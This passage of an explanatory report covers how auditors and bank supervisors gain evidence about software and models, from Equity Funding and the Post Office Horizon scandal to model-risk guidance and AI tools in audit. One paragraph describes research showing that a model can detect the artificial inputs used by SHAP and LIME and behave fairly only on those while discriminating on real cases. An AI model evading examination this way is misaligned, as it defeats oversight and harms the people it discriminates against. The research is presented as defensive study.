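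Equity Funding's general controls were very weak. People outside the computer department could use its machines, programs and files, and they did much of the work of creating false records. Even a perfectly written program would have offered little protection against them.

### Why auditors could not stay outside

Auditing around the computer became harder as paper disappeared. The AICPA's *Management, control, and audit of advanced EDP systems* (1977) warned that automated controls often left no visible evidence that they had operated. For example, a program may check an invoice without recording anything, where a clerk would have signed it. The guidelines also warned that people could alter computer records without leaving a trace, and that the records might provide little audit evidence unless access was controlled.

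The guidelines urged auditors to get involved while companies were still designing their systems, when controls were cheaper to add. A GAO standard also called for auditors to review the design of new systems, though GAO accepted that this would not always be feasible. However, an external auditor who helps design a system may later have to judge it, so this advice has to be reconciled with the auditor's independence.

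In April 2001 the AICPA issued SAS 94, *Effect of information technology on the auditor's consideration of internal control*. The Journal of Accountancy noted that electronic records had by then replaced paper documents. The PCAOB's *AU Section 319* warned that when evidence exists only in electronic form, an auditor's ability to get enough assurance from testing transactions and balances alone would "significantly diminish". Agreement between sales records and invoices is weak evidence if the same person can edit both files.

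The 1977 guidelines noted that auditing standards did not let an auditor rely completely on controls for material amounts, so the auditor also had to test the figures. The PCAOB's latest amendments, published in the Federal Register (2024), emphasise controls over information technology and require auditors to evaluate the reliability of outside information that a company gives them in electronic form. That rule would cover electronic versions of Equity Funding's forged bank documents.

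### Testing a control once

Most auditors today test what the important controls in a client's accounting software do, rather than reading the code line by line. They then test the general controls that prevent anyone from changing those controls without permission.

Suppose a company's software pays a supplier only if the invoice matches an order and a delivery record, and allows prices to differ by up to 2%. The auditor enters a matching invoice, one priced 3% too high, and one with no delivery record. If the software pays the first and blocks the other two, the auditor has tested each of these rules once. The auditor also checks the software's settings and whether anyone can override the block.

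A person doing the same job would need a much larger test. If a clerk misses 5% of bad invoices at random, the chance of catching all 25 in a test is

0.95²⁵ = 28%.

The auditor would have to test about 60 bad invoices to have less than a 5% chance of missing the problem. One test per rule can be enough for the software because it applies each rule the same way to every invoice.

The test remains useful only while the software stays the same. The auditor examines how the company approves and tests changes, whether the people who write them can also install them, and who has accounts that can alter programs or data directly. To see whether the company follows its rules, the auditor takes a sample of the year's changes and traces each one to an approval and a test record. The auditor also needs to look for changes the company never recorded, for example by comparing the dates on installed programs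 with the list of approved changes.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for audits of a public company's internal controls, allows a practice called benchmarking. The auditor tests an automated control to establish a baseline. In later years, the auditor may conclude that the control still works without repeating that test if the general controls over program changes, access and computer operations are effective and the auditor verifies that the control has not changed.

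Benchmarking is suitable when the control belongs to an identifiable program, the software rarely changes, and there is a reliable record of when each program was installed. AS 2201 describes it as especially effective for purchased software that the company can't modify. The auditor still has to establish a new baseline from time to time, and how often depends on the circumstances. If the company changes a file of prices or tax rates that the control uses, the result may be wrong even though the program hasn't changed.

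This evidence combines outside testing with partial inspection (levels 3 and 4 on the report's scale). The auditor needs to know which version of the software is running and who can change it, but not how it does its calculations.

### Relying on another auditor's report

Many companies use an outside firm to run their payroll or process their transactions. If 500 companies used the same payroll firm, 500 auditors might ask to inspect its computers. To avoid this, the payroll firm hires one auditor to examine its controls and gives the auditor's report to its customers and their auditors.

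The AICPA set rules for these reports in SAS 70, issued in 1992. The American version is now called a SOC 1 report, and the international equivalent follows ISAE 3402. Both come in two types. A type 1 report covers the description and design of the controls on a particular date. A type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, and lists the auditor's tests and results. A customer's auditor who wants to rely on the controls needs evidence that they worked, so a type 1 report is not enough.

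A customer's auditor has to check what the report leaves out. The report may cover only January to September when the customer's year ends in December, or exclude another firm that stores the data. It also usually assumes that customers have controls of their own. If a factory forgets to tell the payroll firm that an employee has left, it may keep paying that person even if the payroll firm's controls work perfectly.

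These reports allow an auditor to rely on software that neither the auditor nor the client can inspect. They provide evidence that the provider controls access, tests its changes and investigates errors, but they do not certify that every payslip is right. The auditor combines this evidence with tests of the payroll.

### When the software does not stay the same

Testing one invoice per rule assumes that the software treats similar cases alike and will work the same way next month as it does today. Both assumptions can fail for an AI model.

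Suppose a company replaces its invoice-matching software with a language model that reads each invoice and decides whether to pay it. Many such models choose their words partly at random, so the same invoice may pass one day and fail the next. The company can often turn off most of this randomness, but the model still has no explicit 2% rule that an auditor can test once. It might block an overpriced invoice in one layout and pay it in another. If it misses 5% of bad invoices, it will still pass a test with a single bad invoice 95% of the time. The auditor would have to sample the model's decisions as if a clerk had made them, and the result would apply only to invoices like those in the sample.

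A company usually decides when to update purchased software installed on its own computers, but a vendor that runs an AI model on its own servers may replace the model without involving the company, and perhaps without telling it. The baseline then describes a model the company no longer uses. A contract that fixes the version would help, as would a record of every update and a new test after each one. Audit firms that certify AI tools for their own staff have the same problem.

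A service provider's report could also show that the vendor approves and records updates properly. It would be much weaker evidence about the model's decisions, because a vendor could have excellent controls over who can change a model and still not know which invoices it will get wrong.

### Horizon

Conventional software can also fail in ways that a simple test won't find, as the British Post Office's Horizon system did. The technology company ICL, later part of Fujitsu, built Horizon to record transactions and calculate how much cash and stock each branch should hold. The Post Office began installing it in 1999. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and their contracts made them responsible for losses caused by their own carelessness or error.

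If Horizon showed that a branch should have £30,000 in cash and the subpostmaster counted £25,000, the Post Office generally treated the £5,000 difference as a real loss and demanded payment. The subpostmaster might have made a mistake or stolen the money, or the £30,000 might have been wrong. Subpostmasters had little means of proving that Horizon's figure was wrong, because the detailed system records belonged to the Post Office and Fujitsu.

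Horizon sometimes produced false shortages. In Dalmellington, Scotland, in 2015, it recorded one £8,000 cash transfer four times, which made a branch appear £24,000 short. Other faults appeared only in unusual circumstances, such as a connection lost mid-transaction, so thousands of normal transactions could go through correctly without revealing them.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon evidence. The Post Office, which could bring its own criminal prosecutions, prosecuted about 700 of them. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, of stealing £74,609, although her defence argued that Horizon might be at fault. The judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. That autumn, a Fujitsu engineer had written a note about a fault that caused false balances at about 60 branches, but nobody gave the note to her defence.

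### What auditors had reported

After auditing the Post Office's accounts for the year to March 2011, Ernst & Young reported in a letter to management that it had again found weaknesses in the controls operated by the Post Office's outside computer suppliers. It recommended stronger control over program changes, better separation of duties among the people making them, and closer review of the user accounts that gave staff special access. Auditors who have not read a system's software rely on these controls to justify trusting it.

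The warning did not prove that any branch's balance was wrong, and the weaknesses did not prevent an audit opinion on the company's accounts. An auditor who finds weak computer controls can test the totals more, for example by comparing them with bank records. But a single branch's balance needs to be accurate to a much smaller amount than the company's accounts do. If 20 branches each had a false shortage of £24,000, the total of £480,000 could be far too small to matter in the accounts of a company that handles billions of pounds, but each shortage would be enough to ruin a subpostmaster. False shortages at some branches could also cancel out false surpluses at others.

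An unqualified opinion on the Post Office's accounts did not justify using Horizon's figure for one branch as proof of theft. A prosecutor would have needed evidence about that branch, such as the full transaction records, a list of known faults, and a log of any changes made from outside the branch.

The High Court examined Horizon after 555 claimants, led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, sued the Post Office. In December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon was not remotely robust, and that faults in the system had caused false shortages many times. He also found that Fujitsu staff could add or change transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had denied for years. A few days before the judgment, the Post Office had agreed to pay £57.75 million to settle the case.

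The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, including Misra's. In May 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law.

In July 2025, a public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, published the first volume of its report, which dealt mainly with the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Williams found that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. He also concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data was always accurate.

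### The legal presumption

A change in English law had made Horizon's figures harder to challenge. From January 1986, a 1984 Act required prosecutors using a computer record as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended abolishing this rule because it thought the rule was difficult to satisfy in practice and that most computer errors were either obvious or came from the data people had entered. Parliament repealed the rule in 1999, and the repeal took effect in 2000, as Horizon was reaching the branches.

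Courts then fell back on an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless evidence showed otherwise. This is reasonable for a simple device whose faults are easy to see. The evidence of Horizon's faults, however, was in the files of Fujitsu and the Post Office. Defendants needed those files to challenge the presumption, but had trouble getting them without first showing that something was wrong.

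Under the standards described above, an auditor needs evidence that a system's controls work before relying on them, and has to find other evidence after a warning like Ernst & Young's. The criminal courts had accepted computer records with less evidence that the system worked, even though they require a higher standard of proof than an audit does.

In 2020 a group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall and the software expert Peter Ladkin, proposed that anyone relying on computer evidence should first disclose the system's known errors, its record of changes, and any reviews of its security and reliability. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming the legal presumption that computers work correctly, and suggested that any new rule should distinguish complex software from routine digital evidence such as text messages and breathalyser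 readings. The presumption was still in force when the consultation closed that April.

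## Credit-loss models in banks

Subpostmasters had little chance of challenging Horizon's figures because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the evidence. In 2011, US bank supervisors tried to prevent a similar problem inside banks by asking them to have each model tested by people who had not built it and who had enough authority to get it changed. The supervisors also asked for more explanation of a model than auditing standards usually do.

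The supervisors' guidance advises a bank's managers on how to control their models. It is not an audit standard and does not bind the bank's auditor. It matters to audits because some of the models it covers calculate how much a bank expects to lose on its loans, which is often the hardest estimate in its accounts. The auditor can also use the bank's tests of those models as evidence.

### Expected losses

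Banks deduct an allowance from their loans for the money they don't expect to get back. Under the old accounting rules, they generally recorded a loss only once it was probable. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said this had made banks recognise losses too late.

Banks now have to forecast losses on loans that borrowers are still repaying. The international standard IFRS 9 has required this since 2018, and the US method, current expected credit losses (CECL), has applied to large listed companies since 2020 and to others since 2023. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Revises Loan Loss Guidance as Accounting Change Nears* (2019) reported that most banks would have to record losses much sooner. Under CECL, a bank bases its estimate on its past losses on similar loans, current conditions and "reasonable and supportable forecasts".

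A simple version multiplies the probability that the borrower defaults by the share of the loan the bank would then lose and the amount lent. For a loan of $1 million with a 2% probability of default and a 40% loss if that happens, the expected loss is

0.02 × 0.40 × $1,000,000 = $8,000.

If a five-year loan has a 2% chance of default each year, the chance of default at some point is 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. The expected loss over the loan's life is then about $38,400, ignoring repayments and the time value of money. CECL requires the lifetime figure from the day the bank makes the loan. IFRS 9 starts with the losses from defaults in the next 12 months, here $8,000, and switches to the lifetime figure if the risk of default rises significantly. A bank using IFRS 9 therefore has to judge when a rise is significant.

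The economic forecast can matter more than any detail of the calculation. A bank with $10 billion of loans might expect 2% of them to default next year in normal conditions and 5% in a recession, and expect to lose 40% of the balance on each default. If it puts the chance of a recession at 20%, the average default rate is 2.6% and the expected loss is $104 million. Raising the chance of a recession to 40% raises the expected loss to $128 million. An auditor can check the loan balances and past defaults, but the extra $24 million comes from a judgment about the economy.

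Relationships in past data can also stop holding. In April 2020, US unemployment rose to almost 15%, but government support and payment holidays kept many borrowers from defaulting. Models based on earlier recessions tended to predict losses that did not occur, and many banks adjusted the results by hand.

### The 2011 guidance

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out their approach in *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. They warned that a model may contain errors and that a bank may use a sound model for the wrong purpose. The second mistake had proved costly at AIG, whose default model left out demands for collateral.

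The main safeguard was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective people who could identify a model's weaknesses and get them fixed. They needed the right incentives, technical competence and influence within the bank. An expert whose bonus depended on a model's approval would have a reason to keep quiet about its weaknesses, and an independent expert whom managers could ignore could do little to get them fixed.

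The supervisors did not think a model's users could do this job alone, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. A lending department, for example, has less reason to complain when a model makes its loans look too safe than when it makes them look too risky.

A full validation had to cover the model's conceptual soundness, its continuing operation and its results. Validators assessed conceptual soundness by examining the theory, data, assumptions and calculations, and comparing them with published research and industry practice. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked. Validators also changed the inputs to see how the output responded. If raising the unemployment forecast from 5.0% to 5.1% doubled the expected losses, the model would probably be unstable.

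Once the bank was using the model, it had to keep checking the data, control changes to the code, and record when staff overrode the model's output. If staff did so often, or if their changes consistently improved the results, the model probably needed revision. Banks also compared the model with other models or outside data, but the supervisors warned that a close match could create false comfort.

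The last part was to compare the model's forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers had not used to build it. If a model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 2% chance of default, it predicts 20 defaults. If borrowers default independently, the number will usually fall between about 11 and 29, so 35 defaults would call for an investigation. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, and a large miss may come from the economic forecast rather than the formula that rates borrowers.

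A model can also rank borrowers well but predict losses badly. Suppose it predicts default rates of 1%, 2% and 4% for three groups of borrowers, and the actual rates are 2%, 4% and 8%. The model ranks the groups correctly, which may be enough to decide who should get a loan, but an allowance based on its predictions would be half as large as it should be.

The supervisors wanted banks to review each model at least once a year. If validators found significant problems, the bank was supposed to stop using the model or tightly restrict its use until it had fixed them. Banks could also protect themselves by holding extra capital or using cautious assumptions. But any adjustment to a figure in the published accounts still had to follow accounting rules, so a bank that distrusted its model could not double its allowance just to be safe.

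When a bank had full access to a model, this process covered levels 2 to 4 on the scale of explanation (a description, outside testing and inspection of the logic). Reading the logic of a simple credit formula also comes close to level 5 because, unlike with a neural network, a reviewer can see how many points each fact about a borrower adds to the score.

### Vendor models

Many banks buy models whose code they cannot see. The 2011 guidance required banks to validate these models too. Vendors had to provide test results, evidence about the design, and a clear account of the model's limitations. The bank had to test whether the model suited its own customers and compare the vendor's predictions with its own results. When it could not inspect the code, it was supposed to rely more on changing the inputs and comparing the model's output with that of other models.

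These tests matter because a model that works well nationally may fail at a particular bank. A vendor might have built its model from the records of salaried workers in large cities, while the bank lends mainly to farmers, whose income arrives once or twice a year. The bank could run invented records of farmers with different harvests and debts through the model, then compare its predictions with those of a simple model of the bank's own. Later, it could count the actual defaults. These tests could show, without access to the vendor's code, that the model treats a normal gap between harvests as a sign of trouble.

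The PCAOB later accepted a similar mix of evidence for specialists' proprietary models. The bank supervisors went further, asking banks to test the model repeatedly against their own results and to have a plan in case the vendor went out of business or stopped supporting it.

*Model Risk Management* (2025), written for examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another US bank supervisor, also covers vendors' design evidence and test results. A bank that uses only a few vendor models may not need a separate policy for them if its other policies cover how it selects, uses and validates them.

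### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

In January 2012, nine months after the supervisors issued their guidance, JPMorgan Chase approved a faulty model at its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits. Although the model measured trading risk rather than loan losses, it went through the kind of internal review the guidance described.

The office had built up large positions in credit derivatives and had exceeded its limit for value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the most a portfolio is likely to lose in a day, here with 95% confidence. A new model developed within the office lowered the VaR estimate for 27 January from $132 million to $66 million, bringing the office back under its limit without any sales.

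JPMorgan published an internal investigation a year later. The new model ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff had to copy data between them by hand. One formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates when it should have used their average. For example, if a rate rises from 100 to 104, the correct calculation is

4 ÷ 102 = 3.9%,

but the spreadsheet would calculate

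4 ÷ 204 = 2.0%.

The investigation found that this error probably halved the measured volatility and so reduced the VaR. The bank's model reviewers had noticed that the manual process was prone to error, but approved the model after the office promised to automate the process. The reviewers had tested the model against only limited past data and were under some pressure to finish quickly.

In April, JPMorgan reported that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May it went back to the old model and raised the figure to $129 million. The derivatives lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012. The bank cut its reported first-quarter profit by $459 million because traders had valued some positions too favourably. In September 2013 it agreed to pay about $920 million in penalties to US and British regulators.

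The office already held risky positions, and the faulty model made them look safer, which gave the office room to add to them. The reviewers had access to the spreadsheets, so they did not need a deeper explanation of how the model worked. They could have exposed the error by recalculating a few rows by hand, or by carefully investigating why the new model showed half as much risk as the old one on the same positions. But the office wanted the lower figure, so people there were less likely to object.

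### The 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps effective challenge and the main parts of validation, but is shorter and less demanding.

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Which banks | Banks of all sizes, with less work for those that use few models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
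| Force | Supervisors expected banks' policies to be consistent with it | A bank will not face criticism just for departing from it |
| How often to review a model | At least once a year | Depends on the model, its use and how often it changes |
| Conceptual soundness | Examine the theory, assumptions, data and calculations | Examining the theory may matter for some models, while other tests may be more practical for others |
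| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or operate unsafely. They said the changes reflected fifteen years of experience, advances in modelling and comments from the industry. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models and its model-risk handbook for examiners.

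None of this reduces the evidence an auditor needs. If a bank with $20 billion in assets now validates its loan-loss model every three years, its auditor will have older evidence from the bank and may have to do more testing.

### Explaining machine-learned credit models

The 2026 guidance covers machine learning models that are neither generative nor agentic. They can be hard to validate in the traditional way. A credit model that averages 500 decision trees may have no economic theory for a validator to assess, and reading all the trees would not give anyone a simple reason for its predictions.

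The supervisors therefore accept some substitutes for examining a model's theory. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies give interpretability measures and comparison with other models as examples of tests that may be more practical. Interpretability measures include post hoc explanations, which might show that missed payments influenced a prediction more than income did. Validators still have to check the data and the main design choices, and compare the predictions with later defaults.

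Validators can compare a complex model with a simpler one to find which loans to examine. Suppose a bank has $1 billion of loans and expects to lose 40% of what it lent to each borrower who defaults. A simple formula predicts a 2.0% default rate and a loss of $8 million, while a machine-learned model predicts 1.4% and a loss of $5.6 million. The validators find that most of the difference comes from customers who joined in the past three years. The bank has records of these customers only from good economic times, so the new model may be underestimating their risk, though the simple formula may also be wrong.

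Google argued, in a paper on applying the earlier guidance to AI, that banks should show AI models are sound mainly by continuously testing their outcomes. Google sells AI services to banks, so it has an interest in the answer. The argument has some merit, since AIG's valuation model was public and simple and still produced valuations billions of dollars apart. But loan outcomes can take years to become known, and a model built during a decade of growth may pass every test until the first recession. The 2011 guidance suggested watching early signs of performance when forecasts cover long periods, but not as a replacement for comparing the forecasts with final outcomes.

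How much explanation a bank needs also depends on what it uses the model for. A bank estimating total losses can tolerate errors on individual borrowers if they roughly cancel out. But a US lender that refuses someone a loan must generally give specific reasons if the applicant asks, and an accurate estimate of total losses does not provide those reasons. The same model could therefore be acceptable for setting the loss allowance but unsuitable for deciding who gets a loan.

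### Generative AI

The April guidance left out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which can take actions, because both are new and changing quickly. The supervisors told banks to use their existing risk management to choose suitable controls. They also planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI.

In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for these systems, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework suggests basing the strength of controls on the harm a system could cause, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it, more than on how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can send payments may therefore need tighter controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

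According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a bank may consider several factors when rating a system's risk, including explainability, how easily the bank can reverse a decision and what the decision could cost customers. The bank may then require human approval of important decisions, test the system more rigorously or set tighter limits on what it can do. It may also need to adapt its validation to systems that give varying answers or that a vendor updates continuously. The framework sets no enforceable requirements.

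State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the agencies' umbrella group had published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

These documents leave banks considerable freedom. If a bank used a language model to read company reports and estimate each borrower's chance of default, the April guidance would not cover that model, and the November framework would require no particular test. The bank's auditor would still need sufficient appropriate evidence for the resulting allowance.

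### Britain's approach

The Bank of England's supervisory arm, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), published its own principles in May 2023, and they took effect a year later. KPMG (2023) linked the principles to poor-quality models that banks had submitted for approval, problems with IFRS 9, and a reluctance to spend on managing model risk.

The PRA's *SS1/23* (2023) sets out five principles, which cover identifying models and rating their risk, governing them, developing and using them, validating them independently, and limiting the damage when they have weaknesses. A bank must make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework. The final policy applies only to firms with permission to use internal models for their capital requirements, according to the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023).

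The British principles differ from the new American guidance in two ways. They apply to models that inform business decisions, whatever technology the models use, with no general exclusion for generative AI. They also specifically cover models used for financial reporting, and under them a bank should report to its audit committee on how well it manages the risks of those models. That committee oversees the external audit, so the auditor can learn of weaknesses in a loan-loss model from the report. The PRA had updated the statement by August 2026.

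### What an auditor can take from the bank's validation

An auditor can test model validation as one of the bank's controls by checking who did it, whether they were free to object, and how the bank responded to any objections. The auditor also needs to confirm that the bank used the validated version of the model for the year-end accounts. Because the validators work for the bank, even a good validation report is internal evidence, and the auditor has to repeat some of their tests or find other support for the figure.

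The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 119* (2019) describes the records that the regulator's staff normally expect from a listed lender. These include the lender's policies and controls, the data and main assumptions it used, the validation of its method, and a summary showing how it reached the final allowance. If management adjusts the result for current conditions or a forecast, the records should support the size of the adjustment and show why it was necessary. Management remains responsible for deciding whether the method follows accounting rules, even when another firm supplies it. The bulletin gives the staff's interpretation and is not a formal SEC rule.

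Bank supervisors have similar concerns about the records behind an allowance. Their *Interagency Policy Statement on Allowances for Credit Losses* (2020) covers the design, documentation and validation of the allowance process, and the controls over it.

These records can also help an auditor find an error. For example, suppose a bank has $5 billion of commercial property loans, and its model predicts that 2% will default next year with a 40% loss on each, for an expected loss of $40 million. The validation report shows that actual defaults averaged 2.5% over the past three years, which would make the expected loss $50 million. Management has marked the issue as closed without changing the model or adjusting its result. If materiality is $8 million, the $10 million gap is material. The auditor should ask for evidence that next year's default rate will be lower than the recent average, and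 the bank may have to increase its allowance if it has none.

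## AI tools used by auditors

Auditors now use AI models in their own work to pick out suspicious transactions, read contracts and summarise documents. If a model chooses which transactions to examine, a mistake can leave a misstatement among those nobody looks at. This risk differs from that of a bank's model for setting a loan-loss allowance, which gives the auditor a figure to check.

Auditors are quickly adopting AI tools. ICAEW's *How EY embedded AI agents into its audit operations* (2026) describes how the accounting firm EY uses AI agents, which can carry out several steps of a task on their own, in its audits worldwide. Acts Online's *IFIAR* (2026) reports that an international group of audit regulators found firms adopting AI and automation to work more efficiently and cut repetitive tasks, and that the group considered it essential for people to stay in charge.

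The UK's audit regulator, the FRC, has given unusually detailed advice on how much an audit firm needs to understand about an AI tool, in two documents published in June 2025 and March 2026. Both are guidance, so inspectors still judge firms only against the auditing and quality-management standards.

### What counts as an explanation

The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025) covers everything from simple machine learning to generative AI. It defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, rather than its inner processing. For neural networks, the FRC accepts approximate or post hoc explanations that relate inputs to outputs without describing what happens in between. An audit firm therefore doesn't need a mechanistic account (level 5 on this report's scale) of the output.

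How much explanation is required depends on how the firm uses the tool. If auditors use a language model to research a company and check everything it produces against the sources it cites, the FRC accepts that they may need to document less about the tool, because the checking makes it less important that an AI model wrote the text.

Firms should keep central records of why they chose a model, how they trained and tested it, when staff may use it, and how they made it explainable enough for its purpose. The file for each audit should record what the tool contributed, which version the team used, and what data or prompts the team gave it. A firm that buys a tool may not be able to get all the information about its development, so it can rely partly on an independent assurance report, but it has to judge from the available information whether the tool is explainable enough. If the vendor updates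 the tool continuously without version numbers, the firm should document how it makes sure the tool is still suitable.

### Finding suspicious journal entries

The FRC illustrates its advice with an imaginary firm auditing a listed retailer. The firm has built a tool to look for fraud in the retailer's journals, the entries that record transactions and adjustments in its ledger. Auditors traditionally filter journals with fixed rules, such as selecting entries posted at certain times or above a certain value, but this tool looks for subtler patterns.

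The firm considers two kinds of model. The first uses statistical techniques to find entries in each company's journals that are unusual compared with the rest. It needs no training, though the firm uses data to test and calibrate it. The second is a neural network that learns the company's normal patterns from its current and past data and looks for entries that depart from them. The firm trains it separately for each company and freezes it before use so that it doesn't keep learning during an audit.

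The FRC regards either model as suitable. In both cases, the firm decides that auditors need to know which features of an entry made it look unusual, because the right follow-up depends on the reason. An auditor might start with the invoice if the amount stands out, but check who was using a manager's account if the entry stands out because that manager posted it at midnight. With the neural network, the firm adds software that estimates how much each feature contributed.

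The firm also keeps some of the old rules, because the model only finds entries that are unusual for that company. If managers posted 3,000 of a company's 50,000 journals to the wrong accounts to hide expenses, the model might treat these entries as normal because there are so many of them. A rule that picks out unsuitable pairs of accounts would still find them.

Combining the rules and the model requires a scoring system. In an invented example, each rule an entry breaks adds 3 points, the model adds up to 6, and auditors must investigate any entry that scores 7 or more. If an entry breaks one rule and the model adds 1 point because it looks slightly unusual, it scores 4 and the auditors can leave it. If the model adds 5 points instead, the entry scores 8 and they must investigate it. The FRC's hypothetical firm sets its weights and threshold using both theory and experiments with data.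 It usually ends up with about as many high-risk entries as before, or fewer.

In the most instructive part of the example, the tool flags some journals because their values are unusual for entries with that description posted at that time of day. The auditors find that the values are correct, which makes them suspect the unflagged journals with the same description. They discover that someone recorded the descriptions of those unflagged journals wrongly, although the transactions are genuine.

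If the tool had produced only a list of entries, the auditors might have confirmed that each one was genuine and stopped there. The tool's explanation was useful because they could test it without accepting it as proof, and the test led them to entries the tool had missed.

An explanation is of little use for a fraudulent entry that the tool never selects, because nobody will read the explanation. To find out how often the tool misses fraud, a firm has to test it on journals where the firm already knows which entries are false, for example by planting 100 false entries and counting how many the tool finds. The firm the FRC describes tests its tool on both real and synthetic data.

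### How SHAP and LIME explain an output

The FRC names two techniques for showing which features influenced a neural network's output. One is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It adapts the mathematician Lloyd Shapley's 1953 method for dividing the gains of a joint effort among the participants. SHAP treats the features of an entry as the participants and divides the model's score among them.

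Suppose a model gives the average journal an anomaly score of 10 out of 100. It gives 90 to a large entry posted at midnight. SHAP asks what the score would be if the model knew only some of these facts, which it estimates by filling in the missing features with values from other journals and averaging the results:

| What the model knows about the entry | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither the time nor the amount | 10 |
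| Only the time | 20 |
| Only the amount | 30 |
| Both | 90 |

The effect of each feature depends on which comes first. Adding the time first raises the score by 10, from 10 to 20. Adding it after the amount raises the score by 60, from 30 to 90. SHAP takes the average over both orders:

Time: (10 + 60) ÷ 2 = 35

Amount: (20 + 70) ÷ 2 = 45

The two contributions add up to 80, which is the difference between this entry's score and the average. With 30 features, software would have to try over a billion combinations, so it usually relies on samples or shortcuts.

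LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016, creates many slightly altered copies of the entry and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula might show that the score rises by about 3 points for each extra £1,000 and 5 points for each hour after 6 p.m. The formula describes the model only for entries similar to that one, and it can change if the software draws different copies or defines "close" differently.

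Explanations like these can expose a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained an image classifier to tell wolves from huskies using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed its predictions to 27 students who had studied machine learning, and ten trusted the classifier. After LIME showed that it was relying on the snow, only three did.

The techniques also leave out a great deal. In the journal example, the model's score depends mainly on the combination of a late hour and a large amount. SHAP splits the effect of that combination between the two features, so the auditor can't see that the effect comes from the combination. A second model could score an entry 45 based on the time alone, 55 based on the amount alone, and 90 based on both. SHAP would give the same explanation for both models, 35 for the time and 45 for the amount. But a typical midnight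 entry would score about 20 in the first model and 45 in the second.

A contribution of 35 also shows only that posting at midnight raised this model's score, not that it is a sign of fraud. And the altered entries may be unlike anything in a real ledger, which a dishonest developer can exploit. Dylan Slack and colleagues showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020) that a model can detect these artificial cases and give unbiased results on them, while discriminating by race on real ones. An audit firm that builds its own tool has little reason to disguise how it works, but one that buys a tool can't treat a reassuring SHAP chart as independent evidence about the model.

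Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using SHAP and another interpretability tool. They found that many trusted the tools' output too much and few could accurately describe what it showed. Auditors, who usually know less about machine learning, would need training to do better.

### Language models and agents

SHAP and LIME suit tools that give each transaction a score, but they are much less useful for newer tools that can write three pages about a company's board meetings. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers these newer tools and relies less on explaining individual outputs. ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026) calls the guidance a world first for an audit regulator.

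The FRC identifies three risks to audit quality. The tool's output may be deficient, for example because it contains invented facts, omissions, distortions or faulty reasoning. An auditor may misuse sound output, for instance by treating a summary of the leases in a set of contracts as a summary of the whole contracts. The firm's method may also fail to meet auditing standards even when the tool works and staff use it as intended. A tool that reads all 10,000 of a company's contracts may provide weaker evidence about each one than an auditor who examines 50 closely, and the firm could easily overestimate the benefit of using it.

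Agents add further risks because each step builds on the last. A small error early on may grow, or the agent may gradually lose sight of its goal as it compresses its instructions to save space. If an agent performs ten steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is

0.98¹⁰ = 82%.

The FRC suggests checks by people, simple rules or a second model at the riskiest points in the workflow.

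It groups the ways of reducing the risk of deficient output into four kinds and leaves the firm to judge how to balance them. It illustrates them with two hypothetical tools. One summarises a company's board minutes to help the auditor identify risks. The other reads sales contracts and selects those where the company is most likely to have recorded revenue wrongly.

| Kind of mitigation | Board minutes | Sales contracts |
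|---|---|---|
| System design and development | The tool summarises each meeting, looks for themes across meetings, then combines the results, citing numbered passages | The tool extracts relevant terms, evaluates them in a separate step and calculates a risk score |
| Certification | The firm tests the tool on minutes from companies of different sizes and sectors | The firm tests each prompt and the whole tool, including on deliberately ambiguous contracts |
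| Staff education and governance | Auditors use prewritten prompts and learn that the tool can sound confident when it is wrong | Auditors use prewritten prompts and follow criteria for when the tool is suitable |
| Human review and oversight | The auditor reads the minutes | The auditor considers whether the overall result makes sense, and decides cases the tool refers |

### When the firm can't see inside

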